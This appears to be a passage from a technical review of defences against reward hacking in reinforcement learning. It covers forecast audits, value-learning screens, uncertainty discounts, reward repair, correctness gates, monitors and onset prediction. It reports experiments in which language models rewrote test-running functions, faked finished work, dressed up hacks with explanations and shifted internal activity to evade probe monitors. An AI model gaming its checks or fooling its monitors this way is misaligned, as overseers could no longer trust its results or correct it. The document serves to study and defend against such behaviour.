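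To look for the cause, the designer can use a second forecaster, trained on different data, to rate the same cases. If the agent only benefited from chance errors, as the literary scout did, the new ratings should average close to 0.5. If they also average about 0.8, either the agent's work misleads both forecasters or the forecasters share a systematic error.

An audit can also miss a problem. Suppose 80 of the 200 cases are unfinished at the deadline, and 96 of the other 120 succeeded. Leaving out the unfinished cases gives a success rate of 0.8 and no gap, while counting them as failures gives 0.48. An agent that lingers where forecasts are high would produce this pattern. A small gap is also not reassuring if the agent can alter how success is measured.

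Audits can do more than detect a problem. Suppose the designer audits each case with probability q and corrects the reward of the audited ones to

forecast + (outcome − forecast)/q

With q = 0.1, a failed case with a forecast of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.9 nine times in ten and −8.1 one time in ten, for an average of zero. Inflating the forecast therefore no longer raises the agent's average reward, as long as the agent doesn't know in advance which cases the designer will audit. However, the learner has to wait for the outcomes of the audited cases, and such large corrections make training noisy.

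### Why calibration doesn't survive training

A forecaster can be well calibrated before the policy is trained and badly calibrated afterwards, even if the forecaster itself doesn't change. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 programs a 0.9 chance of passing. Of these, 960 are real solutions, and 900 of them pass. The other 40 are fragments that only look finished, and they all fail. The overall pass rate is 90%, so the forecaster is calibrated for this group.

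The agent earns 0.9 for either kind of program, but fragments are easier to write, and an honest attempt at a hard problem sometimes gets a lower rating. Training could therefore raise the number of fragments to 600 of every 1,000 programs. If the remaining 400 solutions pass at the old rate, the overall pass rate falls to 37.5%, while the forecast stays at 90%.

The closest experimental evidence is about monitors that judge whether a model is cheating, not about forecasts of value. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems where it could cheat by rewriting the function that ran the tests. The monitors were four larger language models, which judged examples about equally well before Qwen3-4B's training began. During that training, the more capable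 monitors tended to keep more of their accuracy.

In three runs that trained a model against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three judges the model had never trained against fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. This weakens the second-forecaster test, because an answer that fools one judge may fool others too.

The pattern of a monitor's errors mattered more than their number. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping 10% or 30% of the correct labels. These simulated monitors did at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was similar or higher, because random errors gave the model no pattern to learn.

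### Modification-considering value learning

Instead of correcting a reward after the agent has learned from it, a designer can screen each experience first. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, start with data that contains no hacking and use it to train a reward model and a value function. When the agent then meets a reward that differs from the model's prediction, the method makes two copies of the agent. It trains one with the new experience and one without it, for the same number of updates, and scores how each copy then behaves:

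Ĝ = Σ γᵗ r̂(sₜ, aₜ) + γⁿ Q(sₙ, aₙ)

The sum consists of n steps of predicted reward plus the estimated value of what follows. The reward and value estimates stay frozen during the comparison. The agent keeps the experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other copy. Otherwise, the method discards the experience and restarts the episode.

In one test, an agent had to move a box upward, but a cell at the bottom of the grid gave an unintended reward of 5. A copy of the agent that learned from this reward would keep returning to the cell and push the box down. Pushing the box down was still a loss under the frozen estimate, so the method rejected the experience. In a version where the extra reward was at the top and didn't interfere with the task, the method accepted the experience.

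Opryshko and colleagues proved that if the score is always within ε of the true return, the method rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. Suppose the true return is 50 without an experience and 42 with it. At ε = 3, the score is at least 47 without the experience and at most 45 with it, so the method rejects the experience. At ε = 5, the score could be higher with the experience, so the method might accept it. The bound applies to each experience separately, so many small losses could still add up.

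They tested the method on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. Ordinary agents learned the hacks, while agents using the method performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. A simpler method, freezing the reward model after the initial training without screening anything, did nearly as well. It matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks.

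One of the two exceptions was a gridworld where a supervisor was sometimes absent. There, nine of ten runs with the frozen model did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward. In one run with a four-legged robot, the agent also exploited errors in the frozen model until its predicted return was far above anything it could achieve, while its true performance collapsed.

The screening method also relies on a forecast, and it fails when the hack already scores well in that forecast. Opryshko and colleagues give the boat race as an example. If the reward model has learned to give high reward for the bonus items, the method won't reject experiences that teach the agent to circle for them. A reward model that conflates reward and value would probably cause the same problem. In early trials, comparisons over too few steps also favoured an agent that stood still over one that had to cross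 low-reward states to reach a better area.

In a gridworld where a bucket made every tomato look watered, the method worked only when the researchers gave it a model of what was really happening. Without initial hack-free training, it did no better than an ordinary agent. Increasing the number of supervisors from one to ten made it less reliable, even though the change was purely visual. The extra calculations made training on the robot tasks take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

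### Discounting uncertain rewards

Disagreement among forecasters may show where a forecast is unreliable. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses several value estimates and several reward ratings, and scores each action as

J = μ/[1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)]

where μ is the average value estimate, σ_m is the spread of those estimates, σ_h is the spread of the ratings, and λ, α and β set the strength of the discount. With λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, an action with an average of 8 and spreads of 1 and 2 scores 8/4 = 2. The agent would prefer an action worth 5 on which everyone agrees.

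When values are negative, the formula raises the score of uncertain actions instead of lowering it. An action with an average of −8 and the same spreads scores −2, so the agent prefers it to an action certain to be worth −5. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score assumes a positive average.

In the experiments, agents crossed grids containing traps that gave a proxy reward but were harmful. On the largest grid, the agent using the discount visited traps 274 times in the last 100 episodes, compared with 4,289.5 times for a standard agent. Another table in the same paper gives 10 and 141 visits for a grid of that size. A further test separated the parts of the method:

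| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16.2 |
| Both kinds of uncertainty measured, no discount | 13.5 |
| Discount for disagreement among raters only | 9 |
| Discount for disagreement among value estimates only | 4 |
| Discount for both | 0 |

Measuring uncertainty had little effect unless it changed the agent's choices. However, the raters were three programs that Singha had designed to disagree about the traps, so their disagreement showed where the traps were. If real raters all believed the same false claim, their ratings would have a spread of zero.

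The agent avoided traps but still didn't do the task well. Its true return was −4.0, which is better than −19.8 but still negative. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between observed and true return, but the listed averages, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1.

### Repairing a proxy reward

Human judgement can also correct a reward after an agent has exposed its faults. The repair method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keeps the designer's proxy and learns a correction g:

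r̂(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

An agent trains on the current reward. A person then compares its runs with runs from a reference policy, which doesn't have to be good. The program fits g to the person's preferences, and the cycle repeats.

Many corrections can fit the same preference. Suppose the proxy gives a total reward of 50 to a run that lingers and 20 to one that finishes, and the person prefers the one that finishes. The correction could raise the finishing run's total or lower the lingering run's. The method penalises changes to the run the person preferred, so it tends to lower the lingering run's total. When the proxy already ranks the two runs as the person does, the method penalises changes to both. These penalties fade over time in case the proxy's fault is that it gives too little reward somewhere.

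People compare complete runs instead of clips of a second or two. This makes the conflation that Marklund and colleagues describe less likely, because the rater doesn't have to imagine what comes next. But if the run stops before the outcome, the comparison still depends on the rater's forecast.

The researchers tested the method on pandemic policy, insulin treatment, traffic control and a gridworld with tomatoes. With the number of preferences they allowed, it matched or beat every alternative that learned from preferences or used the reference policy as a constraint. Each result is an average of only three runs, and a program generated the preferences from the true reward. In the insulin task, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse.

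Once the agent's policy stops changing, it provably performs at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes that preferences are perfectly consistent and based on regret, and that every pair of collected runs is compared. The simulated preferences in the experiments didn't meet these conditions because they were noisy and depended on total reward.

### Paying only for correct answers

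When a program can check the final answer, the designer can make intermediate rewards depend on the result. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a language model that answered questions by searching for documents. Verma at first rewarded only correctness, then switched to a sum of five parts: an answer score from 0 to 1, a bonus for basing the answer on the retrieved documents, and penalties for excessive searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands.

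By training step 1,000, the model's reward was about 0.50, but its share of exactly correct answers on separate questions had dropped from about 26.8% to 19.9%. About 88% of its answers appeared to be based on the documents. Training later collapsed into overlong output, and doubling the length limit didn't prevent another collapse.

Verma replaced the sum with a correctness gate:

reward = F + F·σ(F) × (bonus − penalties)

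where σ is the logistic function. The multiplier F·σ(F) is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 at F = 0.5 and 0.73 for a right one. With a net bonus of 0.6, a wrong answer used to earn 0.6, more than a half-right answer with no bonus. Under the gate it earns nothing. The gate also removes the penalties from wrong answers, so a model that is going to fail loses nothing by making dozens of useless searches first.

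In Verma's comparisons, training without the gate did not collapse but gave worse results, and a gate with a fixed setting did worst. Verma had not finished testing the separate bonuses and penalties. One test ran out of memory, one stopped early and one had not begun. Verma warns that the gate does not help when nearly every answer is wrong, because it then blocks almost all the intermediate reward.

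Verma's bonuses measured search behaviour rather than expected success. With step scores, a gate would still let the model gain reward by adding filler to correct answers. Suppose a three-step solution has scores totalling 2.7 and is right 90% of the time, while ten steps of filler followed by an answer total 8.0 and are right only 50% of the time. The gated reward would average about 2.4 for the first and 4.0 for the second. The designer would also have to limit the total, for instance by using the lowest step score instead of the sum.

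### Putting a monitor's score into the reward

Wong and colleagues used language models to monitor a model's answers and small classifiers, called probes, to monitor its internal activity. The model lost reward when a monitor flagged an answer, but most runs in the programming task still ended in hacking.

The model learned to make its hacks look legitimate. Against a judge, the share of hacks followed by an explanation rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Against a probe, the model first used hacks that the probe already missed. After hacking became common, the model's internal activity also shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score.

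A weak penalty didn't stop the hacking, and a strong one could become the main thing the model learned from. When the penalty grew with the probe's score and had twice the weight of correctness, the model in 40% of runs ended up giving only wrong answers that the probe rated as safe.

The researchers also tried screening, which drops flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. With probes, this prevented the shift in internal activity, but the model could still use hacks that the probe had always missed. With judges, screening had no advantage over penalties.

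Combining several changes worked better. Wong and colleagues lowered the threshold for flagging, used easier problems, and added either a more capable judge or screening with a probe. In a medical task where the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, this cut hacking by about 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography-writing task, using the judge cut invented facts by 86 points, but using the probe cut them by only 9.

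### Predicting when hacking will begin

A designer may be able to choose a safer training plan in advance. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines the onset of hacking as the first training step where at least half of a model's attempts are hacks. In 325 recorded training runs on programming problems, models that hacked more often at first didn't always reach this point sooner.

Their simulator tracks the chances that an attempt at each problem is correct, a hack or neither. It learns from earlier runs how each batch of attempts changes those chances, then simulates a new plan many times. Using ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the typical onset of hacking for eight plans with a 4-billion-parameter model to within 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of each plan were off by 23.5%.

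The researchers used the simulator to find orderings of the same problems that delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6%. They also found that ordering problems from easy to hard made hacking worse. Wong and colleagues saw less hacking with an easier set of problems, in 60% of unmonitored runs compared with 100%. This is compatible with the easy-to-hard result because Wong and colleagues changed the difficulty of the problems rather than their order.

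The simulator needs earlier runs in the same environment and a reliable way to label hacks. If the hack is an inflated forecast of a result ten years away, nobody can yet label it reliably.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for warning signs of reward hacking during training. They repeatedly showed the model a programming solution and asked whether it was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might exploit the tests. Two other models scored the replies. The scores rose before hacking became common, and high scores predicted later hacking even when few hacks were visible.

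In the main run, the share of attempts passing the flawed tests rose to 86%, while the share passing the complete tests peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%. When the researchers switched to the true reward, visible hacking declined but the warning scores stayed high. Hacking returned quickly when they restored the flawed reward. If they had trained the model to lower its warning scores, it might have learned to give different replies without becoming less likely to hack, as happened with the monitors.

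### Which forecasts the defences need

Researchers have tested minimum-based step scores, hindsight simulation and MONA on rewards that contain a forecast. The experiments in this section tested reward hacking more generally, and several of the defences themselves depend on forecasts.

| Method | What the experiments tested | Forecast the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Modification-considering value learning | Unintended bonuses and faulty observations | The future behaviour and return of two copies of the agent |
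| Uncertainty discounting | Misleading rewards in traps, and simulated robots | Value estimates that disagree where they are wrong |
| Reward repair | Hand-written rewards with missing or badly weighted goals | None, if raters see the outcome |
| Correctness gate | Rewards for search behaviour | None, if a program can check the answer |
| Monitors | Altered tests, agreement with patients and invented facts | The chance that an answer is a hack |
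| Onset prediction | Loopholes in programming tasks | The future course of training |

Designers can audit these forecasts too. For example, people can examine a random sample of the answers a monitor passed. If they find 20 hacks in a sample of 100, the true share among all passed answers is probably between 12% and 28%, regardless of how accurate the monitor was before training.
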